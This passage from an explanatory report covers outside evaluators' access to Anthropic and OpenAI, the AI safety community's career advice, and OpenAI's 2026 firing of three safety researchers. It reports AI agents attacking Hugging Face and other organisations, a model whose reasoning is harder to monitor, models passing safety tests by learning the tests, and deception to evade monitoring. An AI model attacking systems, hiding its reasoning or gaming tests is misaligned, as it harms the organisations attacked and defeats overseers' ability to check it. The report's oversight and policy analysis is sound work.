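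METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had been low in July. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than on trust in Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

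Agreement on those grounds is not very reassuring, because it lasts only until the models improve. The review also supports the case against relying on public documents, since METR thought less of the monitoring after seeing the private ones.

METR called this review relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

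### Employee-like access

Anthropic had already announced better terms for later work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic said it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not make all the relevant information public, because some would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. It would therefore let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

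Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees could use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams did. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It could still demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR could publicly object to them as long as it did not reveal what they covered.

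Few evaluators had terms this good. Anthropic was developing three levels of access, with METR on the top one. Evaluators on the lowest level did narrow investigations and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, started at that level. Evaluators on the middle level would receive more information and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could challenge.

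Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that AI companies let evaluators interview staff privately, publish on time and disclose any limits on their access. Private interviews would matter most to the employees this report covers, because a researcher whose managers had refused her computing power could tell an evaluator about it.

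### OpenAI's arrangements with evaluators

OpenAI was more guarded. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, its leaders agreed to let METR investigate. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while the safety researcher Tomek Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry, and METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the agents' logs.

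Even a limited inquiry had a large effect. METR's report on the inquiry alarmed Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation days later drew wide attention to the dangers of AI.

OpenAI announced in October that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. By then OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues over their handling of sensitive information, which they disputed.

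### What the companies redacted

Anthropic used its redaction rights most heavily on METR's next major piece of work. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that progress at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve twice as fast has half as long to learn how to control them.

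Readers could not check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

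| METR's work | What METR could use | What companies removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Participation by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Nothing |
| Pilot at OpenAI, announced in October | Work inside the company | Some findings |
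| Study of research speed at Anthropic, 5 November | 11 weeks at the company and extensive private data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The evaluation with the most inside access produced the report with the most information missing. The subject may partly explain this, because competitors would like to copy methods that speed up AI research, whereas revealing a weak monitor would mainly embarrass the lab. Still, the case suggests that giving evaluators better access will not automatically give the public better evidence.

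Critics found this frustrating. One sceptic of a runaway acceleration said the report was "missing too much", and METR's own Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more concrete evidence. Later in November, OpenAI published research on how much AI was speeding up its own work, and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Mother Jones judged OpenAI's data richer than what METR had been able to publish about Anthropic, though OpenAI, unlike METR, was assessing itself.

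METR can still tell the public when the hidden material matters. Alongside the study, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have made that judgement with the same authority.

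How far to rely on the study depends on METR's independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its employees held Anthropic equity at the time of the study. But Anthropic offered one of the study's co-authors a job during the work. The co-author declined, and METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The larger difficulty is that the companies choose their own reviewers, a practice that Reuters found worried experts. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its government examiner, Anthropic could stop inviting METR.

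### The White House accord and the audit laws

Governments had begun to make outside checks less dependent on an invitation from the labs. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Lau and colleagues say the companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary, so a company that hired a friendly auditor or delayed the work would risk criticism but not a fine.

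Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If development continues at the pace of 2026, when a single company could release several major models in a few months, the first mandatory audits will cover systems that do not exist yet.

In early September, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Certification would help the public identify competent evaluators, but it would not give those evaluators access to a company that didn't want to let them in.

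In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, worried that people were talking about verification and auditing before the science could support them. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against settled rules. Companies also do not make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may even score well on a safety test because it learned during training how to pass the test.

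She is right about the hardest risks, but auditors could do useful work before that science exists. They could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, and how many people and how much computing power it assigned to them. An accountant could have checked OpenAI's 20% pledge if the company had defined it properly.

### How much of this goes back to 2024

Outsiders were already checking AI companies' safety work before the resignations at OpenAI gave them a vivid reason to distrust what companies said about it. Stein-Perlman had launched AI Lab Watch, and the group that became METR had tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Kokotajlo told Goldman that by 2022 people at OpenAI had a plan to evaluate the long-term risks of AGI, get companies to make voluntary commitments and use the results as a template for regulation. Anthropic had its own reason to move towards outside review.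 Bowman and colleagues described their 2025 report as practice for obligations the company might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The events of 2024 most clearly influenced the scorecards and people's careers. The OpenAI Files could hardly exist without that year's leaks, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies on their whistleblowing policies, which few people outside the industry had thought about before Vox's reports. After leaving OpenAI, Brundage contributed to the paper on compliance reviews and founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

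The agent incidents of 2026 did much more to get outside evaluators inside the companies. This had begun on a small scale before July, when METR's researcher was already working inside Anthropic. The attack on Hugging Face, METR's inquiry and Coxon's resignation followed. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators embedded access, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reported that Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's own models had attacked real organisations. When Anthropic announced employee-like access in October, it cited its September promise and the White House accord, not anything that had happened at OpenAI in 2024.

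The incidents may have made these laws easier to sign, but they don't explain where the proposals came from. The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed in September 2024 would have required annual outside audits, and California legislators introduced both evaluator bills in 2025. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, so the legislature had almost certainly agreed on the audit requirement before anyone knew of the attack.

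None of this has answered the question Leike raised when he resigned. METR's staff at Anthropic can presumably find out how much computing power the company's safety researchers receive. They probably could not publish the figure, because Anthropic cites compute information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to share.

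## How the AI safety community changed its advice and priorities

People who feared advanced AI had long taken jobs at the leading labs in the hope of making them safer. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team made many in the AI safety community doubt this strategy. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, began advertising fewer OpenAI jobs. But it still advised some people to join AI companies, and safety researchers kept joining them.

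### Safety from the inside

The strategy depended partly on how the companies were structured. On paper, according to Salib, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and most of its board members had no financial stake in the business. The board could dismiss the chief executive. It could also declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, after which Microsoft would have no right to use the company's further technology. A worried researcher could therefore hope that someone with real power would listen.

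Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's early money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the best ways of helping others. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million through their foundation in 2017, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. At the time, both companies presented safety as their main purpose.

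80,000 Hours, which has close ties to the same movement, helped supply the labs with staff. Its 2023 guide, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security among the advantages of working there. The guide, by then called *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, still listed this advantage on 9 May 2024, five days before Sutskever left OpenAI. The charity also advertised some lab jobs that had little to do with safety, because they offered skills, contacts and a reputation that people could use later.

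### The argument over OpenAI's job listings

In early July 2024, the LessWrong user Raemon published *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*. Most of the dispute took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so it reflects the views of vocal members and may not represent the wider community.

Raemon argued that OpenAI had broken its promise on computing power, used secret agreements to hide its staff's criticisms and misled its own board. In Raemon's view, someone with a clear plan might still do good there, but would need unusual skill and independence, and a public job board was a poor way to find such a person. Raemon wanted OpenAI to earn back the community's help through actions that required sacrifice, such as Altman's departure, and did not think an apology or another team like Superalignment would be enough.

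The head of 80,000 Hours' job board replied that the charity had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing an AI catastrophe, but that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. Since the news in May, the charity had stopped advertising OpenAI jobs that were only loosely related to safety. It now listed only information security and direct safety jobs, which were a small percentage of the company's vacancies.

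Critics answered that readers would take the listings as endorsements whatever the charity intended. One compared them to advertising for an environmental manager at BP, who might do useful work cleaning up spills while helping an oil company prosper. Another, who organised AI safety groups, threatened to boycott 80,000 Hours unless it added warnings. A third thought anyone capable of improving safety at OpenAI would not need a job board to tell them about it. That seems right for alignment researchers, but less so for a security engineer at a bank who has never considered that stolen AI models could be dangerous.

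It was also hard to tell which jobs were really about safety. Raemon estimated a 60% chance that one of the listed alignment jobs was mainly about making models more capable. The head of the job board relied largely on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, and said he would reconsider if a team's published research did not match those descriptions. The Superalignment team would have passed this test even while it was short of computing power.

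80,000 Hours kept OpenAI's job listings but made the note beside them less favorable. Within about a month, it had changed "we recommend specific positions" to "we post specific opportunities". It also replaced a reference to "considerations" about working at such companies with "concerns about doing harm", and mentioned concerns about OpenAI's treatment of its staff.

### What 80,000 Hours advises now

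The charity also rewrote its career guide in August 2024, under the title *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Koehler (2024) explained in a forum post with the same title that the charity had decided on the rewrite in May because events over the previous year had made it more worried about these jobs. The charity's overall recommendation was "it's complicated".

The new guide no longer listed shaping a company's approach among the main advantages. It said that wanting to influence a company's culture "probably shouldn't be a big reason" for joining. The first drawback listed in August was the risk of helping to build AI that could cause extreme harm, replacing the competition for jobs, which had come first in May.

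That version was still the basis of the charity's advice in September 2026. 80,000 Hours recommends considering jobs in safety research, security and some policy work. It advises against most others, including marketing and fundraising, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders. It also advises anyone who joins to keep friends and savings outside the company, watch for changes in the job and be ready to quit.

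The charity's podcast became much more urgent that autumn. On 22 October it told lab staff to reassess whether their project was their best chance to delay or control AI that improves itself, and to move immediately if it was not, according to 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026). In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez (2026) asked people in other fields to switch to AI safety. She listed influencing companies "either as employees or external advocates" as one of three priorities, so the charity was still directing people both to jobs inside companies and to advocacy outside them.

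### Inside influence or outside pressure

The case for working inside the labs runs roughly like this:

1. A few companies will probably build the most powerful AI whether or not safety-minded people join them.
2. These companies have the best models and the most computing power, so some safety research is easier to do there.
3. Their employees see private tests and decisions, and may be the first to notice a danger.
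4. The companies need talented staff, so they have a reason to listen to them.
5. If worried employees leave, the public loses the people best placed to warn it.

The case for outside pressure starts from the effects of the jobs themselves:

1. Most jobs at a lab help it build more powerful AI sooner. Safety work can do this too: reinforcement learning from human feedback made models easier to control, but also made them useful enough to sell.
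2. Executives decide how much computing power safety researchers get and whether to act on what they find.
3. High pay, friendships and confidentiality agreements discourage employees from criticising the company.
4. Respected safety researchers can make a company look more careful than it is.
5. The same people could work for a government, an evaluator or a campaign group with fewer of these conflicts.

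The argument about losing witnesses is serious. Salib thought OpenAI was arguably the best place for someone who wanted to sound the alarm about a dangerous system. But Leike told the public about the computing shortage only as he resigned, and Jacob Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears before announcing his departure from Anthropic in September 2026. Alberto reported in *The Singularity Paradox* that Coxon's post had 140 million views within about a day.

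An employee can make that kind of announcement only once, and afterwards she will know less about each new model. Staying is more useful to the public if she can safely report what she sees, so better whistleblower laws strengthen the case for working inside. Without them, outsiders may not learn what she knows until she quits.

People also disagree about whether one person's choice matters. An anonymous expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted argued that one more person working on AI capabilities would make very little difference, because a leading AI conference had about 6,000 authors in 2021. The charity was wary of this reasoning because people could use it to justify harmful work. The same reasoning favours safety jobs, though, because fewer people do them. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on AGI safety, so a single departure removed more than 3% of them.

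Only thirteen people signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, but in July 2026, 1,224 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The 2026 letter was easier for the companies to support because it asked them for no immediate change, whereas the Right to Warn letter had asked them to give up power over their staff.

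Inside and outside pressure can also work together. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wrote that Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill that autumn. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and each order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. Wiblin found the promised changes inadequate and urged Anthropic's staff to object. He thought companies often gave way to public criticism because they feared their employees would come to see them as the villains.

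### Where the money and people went

Funders' published figures are incomplete, but they suggest that whistleblower support and company watchdogs received little money at first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $31,000 in its 2024 round to the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to The Midas Project*.

According to the forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in its 2025 round, including roughly $29 million (86%) for AI work. It recommended only $401,000 combined for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, about 1.4% of the AI money.

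Larger sums went to technical research and, later, journalism. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna fund, gave $36 million to Redwood Research. Redwood's researchers later helped investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but Redwood is mainly a research group, so the whole grant can't be counted as money for monitoring companies. In October 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was paying for coverage of AI.

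This money is not fully independent of the labs. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That would be about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Groups that criticise Anthropic may soon apply for money that depends on its share price. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and the main funder of Transformer, which means that much of the commentary on the labs depends on the same donors.

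Some former OpenAI staff took their experience to outside organisations. Jade Leung, who had led its governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions his project while urging current lab staff to use their influence. Miles Brundage started an institute that promotes outside audits.

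But others changed labs. Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024, and Schulman followed in August. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, went to work there too. In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Transformer found that this was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The events of 2024 seem to have damaged many safety researchers' trust in OpenAI more than their belief in working at a lab.

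The labs were also recruiting outside experts. Hashim (2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*) listed economists and philosophers who had recently left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a former White House adviser, Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI. Ball argued that decisions inside the companies would matter more than most people realised. Hashim worried that the companies were absorbing the people best qualified to criticise them. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in the fields compared.

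### Other reasons for the change

Some critics had opposed 80,000 Hours' listings for jobs at AI labs long before the resignations. A commenter in the LessWrong thread had emailed the charity about them fourteen months earlier and complained publicly in early 2024. The forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* reproduces part of the email, in which the commenter objected to OpenAI and Anthropic jobs appearing without warnings. The charity removed a listing in response to each complaint but kept its general policy until after the May departures.

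Those departures also changed how people saw the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023. Salib thought the attempt could at first be seen as ordinary corporate politics, but that this became harder to believe after the safety team's leaders left. 80,000 Hours puts the board crisis first among the concerns about OpenAI in its guide, so the resignations were not the only reason it changed its mind.

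The defeat of SB 1047 in September 2024 gave people a separate reason to work on policy. The forum post *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* argued that the fight over the bill had shown that the companies' interests conflicted with safety, and that the movement needed more advocates to counter their lobbying. This is one writer's view, but it fits Tuna and Moskovitz's support for policy advocacy and lobbying. They had been funding outside work on AI risk since about 2015, when they gave the Future of Life Institute $1 million.

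The urgency of late 2026 came mostly from newer events. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) credited OpenAI with pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security. But outside testers then told the company they could not determine whether its Astra model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. She concluded that competition would keep any company from slowing down alone, however much its leaders and staff wanted to.

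Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, was trying to influence the company from a more powerful position. By November 2026 he sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. In a series of public lectures that month, published with an introduction as Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said the chance of an AI takeover was roughly even if companies built AI as fast as they could. Speaking only for himself, he said they should probably slow down now.

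## The 2026 OpenAI dismissals as a test of the protections

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said OpenAI was punishing them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. All three could criticise OpenAI openly as soon as they left, which they could hardly have done in early 2024. But no law in force clearly protected their dealings with people outside the company, which OpenAI seems to have objected to most.

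### A leak about a less readable model

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, in which they argued that companies should preserve researchers' ability to read it. They worried that new designs would let models think more without writing it down.

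According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt.

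Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt was helping METR with it, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to meetings at the same hour and fired them.

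Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny giving any to anyone outside OpenAI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni posted on 8 October, also argues that they had no reason to leak, because the article had undermined their own work on an agreement between companies. This is a good argument against a deliberate leak to the press, but a weaker one against the possibility that one of them told a trusted outsider too much.

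### The two accounts

The researchers say that OpenAI gave them its reasons orally and never explained in writing what information they had mishandled.

| | What the researcher says OpenAI objected to | The researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | Communicating with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out rules for the inquiry |
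| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI has said throughout that the three broke its rules on information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a 9 October statement in which the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the researchers had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with evaluators. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed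 with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI has a reasonable case. The design of its models is one of its most valuable secrets, and even Anthropic's generous terms for METR exclude it. When messages delete themselves, an investigator can't use them to clear or implicate anyone, although Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Worrying about the pace of AI was evidently not enough to get someone fired, since by the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter on slowing automated AI research, which the company endorsed.

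But OpenAI has not said what the three shared, whom they shared it with or which rules they broke. Its explanation of Wang's dismissal is especially unclear. An early company statement, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, accused the employees of violating policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. A spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the company did not object to the access itself. Perhaps it objected to something Wang did afterwards, but Wang says she told nobody else what the email contained.

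### What they could say after leaving

If the three had left OpenAI in early 2024, they would probably have had to choose between their vested equity and their right to criticise the company. In 2026 they posted their letter within about a week, gave their own accounts on X, and later in October talked to a national newspaper. OpenAI argued with them in public, but there is no sign that it tried to silence them.

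The dismissed employees' freedom to speak suggests that OpenAI had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, as its spokesperson said in Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. That freedom is the clearest benefit they got from the events of 2024. It is not publicly known what they signed when they left or whether they had equity that OpenAI could stop them from selling.

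Confidentiality still made it hard for them to defend themselves. If the proposal Balesni gave Greenblatt contained no secrets, publishing it would help show this, but he could be taking a legal risk if OpenAI disagreed about what was secret. OpenAI has a similar difficulty, because it can't describe a leaked design in detail without revealing more of it. Outsiders therefore have to decide whom to trust without seeing the disputed information.

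### Whether the Right to Warn principles would have helped

OpenAI never adopted the letter's four principles, which would have protected the researchers' public criticism and Korbak's complaint to colleagues that METR might not get enough access. His conversations with METR also resemble reports to the independent expert body that the signatories wanted.

It is harder to say whether the letter's principles would have protected Balesni, because the signatories let companies keep trade secrets out of open criticism. If he removed the secrets from his proposal, he was sharing the kind of criticism the signatories meant to protect. If he passed on details of an unreleased design, he could have relied only on their most controversial principle, which allows disclosing confidential information as a last resort. Even then, he would have had to explain why Greenblatt needed those details to understand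 the risk.

The signatories did not ask companies to give dismissed employees written reasons or an independent hearing. OpenAI could have adopted all four principles, fired the three researchers and said the same thing it said in October. The researchers could then have accused OpenAI of breaking its promise, but they would have had nobody to decide whether it had.

### Talking to an evaluator under California law

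SB 53, which was in force by then, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines these to include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Korbak studied how well people could monitor models, Balesni tested whether models behaved as intended, and Wang helped lead the programme that set out the case for the models' safety. LawAI expects the law to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, so all three probably qualified for protection.

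They would have difficulty claiming protection because of whom they talked to. The law, as published on the legal reference site FindLaw, does not include outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood among those who may receive a protected report, and California's older labour law doesn't add them. An OpenAI employee who tells METR about a dangerous model therefore has no clear protection, even if the company has invited METR in and assigned her to help it. LawAI points out that the evaluators have none either.

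The three might have a better claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. Balesni took his worries about unreadable models to a senior executive, and SB 53 protects warnings to someone with authority over the employee. But he would have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe OpenAI's activities posed a specific danger of catastrophe. The law lists a model escaping its developer's control among the catastrophic risks, but he was arguing about designs that companies might adopt, and a court could treat his warning as a disagreement over policy. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy complained in San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball".

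If a court accepted that Balesni's warning qualified for protection and had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. It would presumably cite the Signal messages. A court order against retaliation would stay in force during an appeal, but it could not stop the company from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct, which is what OpenAI says it did.

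California law would have protected Korbak if he had gone to the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, with reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken the law. Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Korbak instead talked to METR, as OpenAI had appointed him to do. California thus gives an employee more protection for going to a prosecutor without the company's knowledge than for talking to an evaluator with its approval.

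### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending, so it could not help the researchers. If it had been in force, Balesni would have found it easier to argue that the law protected his warnings to executives, because the bill would cover smaller dangers than SB 53 does. The researchers could also have taken a retaliation claim to a jury, even if they had agreed to private arbitration.

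But the bill, like SB 53, is designed for reports to officials and to people inside the company. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the bill did not yet address the full range of pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. The October dismissals are a reason to add evaluators to the people an employee may safely tell. Congress would have to define who counts as an evaluator, since anyone can claim to be one, and would probably want to require evaluators to keep companies' secrets. California's new scheme for certifying evaluators could provide a list. A simpler version would protect an employee only when she talks to an evaluator her company has already given access.

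### OpenAI's own channels

OpenAI's reporting policy, which it had expanded in January, let employees take safety concerns to its Compliance team or an anonymous hotline. It is not publicly known whether any of the three used either. They seem to have argued their case openly with colleagues and executives.

In the policy, OpenAI also promised not to punish staff for good-faith reports to outside authorities. METR is not an authority, and the researchers say they did not know exactly what OpenAI allowed them to do with METR. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". OpenAI says the policies the researchers broke were clear. Both could be true if the company had firm general rules on secrets but had not yet decided how they applied to an outside inquiry. In that case, it would have been wiser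 for OpenAI to decide this before firing people under those rules.

After their dismissal, the three sent their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to state how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

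Wang's account is discouraging for anyone thinking of using an internal channel. She says she reported her own mistake to the executive within minutes and asked the IT department again to remove her access. If OpenAI later used that mistake against her, other employees who open an email by mistake have a good reason not to report it. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but employees could easily become more cautious even if OpenAI was right to fire him, because they still don't know what he did wrong.

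### The reaction and the letter from Congress

The Journal broke the story on the day of the dismissals. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The word "whistleblowers" doesn't fit the researchers' own account very well. They say they argued for safer practices inside the company and did authorised work with people outside it, not that they secretly exposed wrongdoing.

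Groups that support whistleblowers used the case to attack the White House accord, which Greg Brockman had signed for OpenAI two days before the dismissals. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Amber Scorah and Alex Turner, Koch (2026) accused OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because a company can welcome evaluators and still decide what its staff may tell them. The three argued more convincingly that, under a voluntary accord, OpenAI made the rules, investigated the suspected breach and decided the punishment, and no outsider could review the result.

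On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

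No reply from OpenAI is publicly known. Rep. Greg Casar had already had trouble getting answers about the company's security incidents, and in a letter his office published in September, he called its unwillingness to provide information "deeply concerning". The House Democrats also complained that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had left out two employees' warnings about poor monitoring of model tests. Like the senators who wrote to Altman in 2024, they could not force Altman to respond. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas once the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, as *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains.

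None of the three is publicly known to have sued either, though they could be pursuing a claim in private. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attacks, not the dismissals. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the case goes ahead, it may reveal internal messages about who warned the company and how it responded.

On the same day, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, although the researchers had feared it would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. All three researchers said publicly that the terms still fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four evaluators, Apollo Research, can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo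 can establish it independently. That gives evaluators a clearer rule, but a nervous employee would also want to know whether OpenAI could punish her for what she told them.

### Two earlier dismissals and the problem of motive

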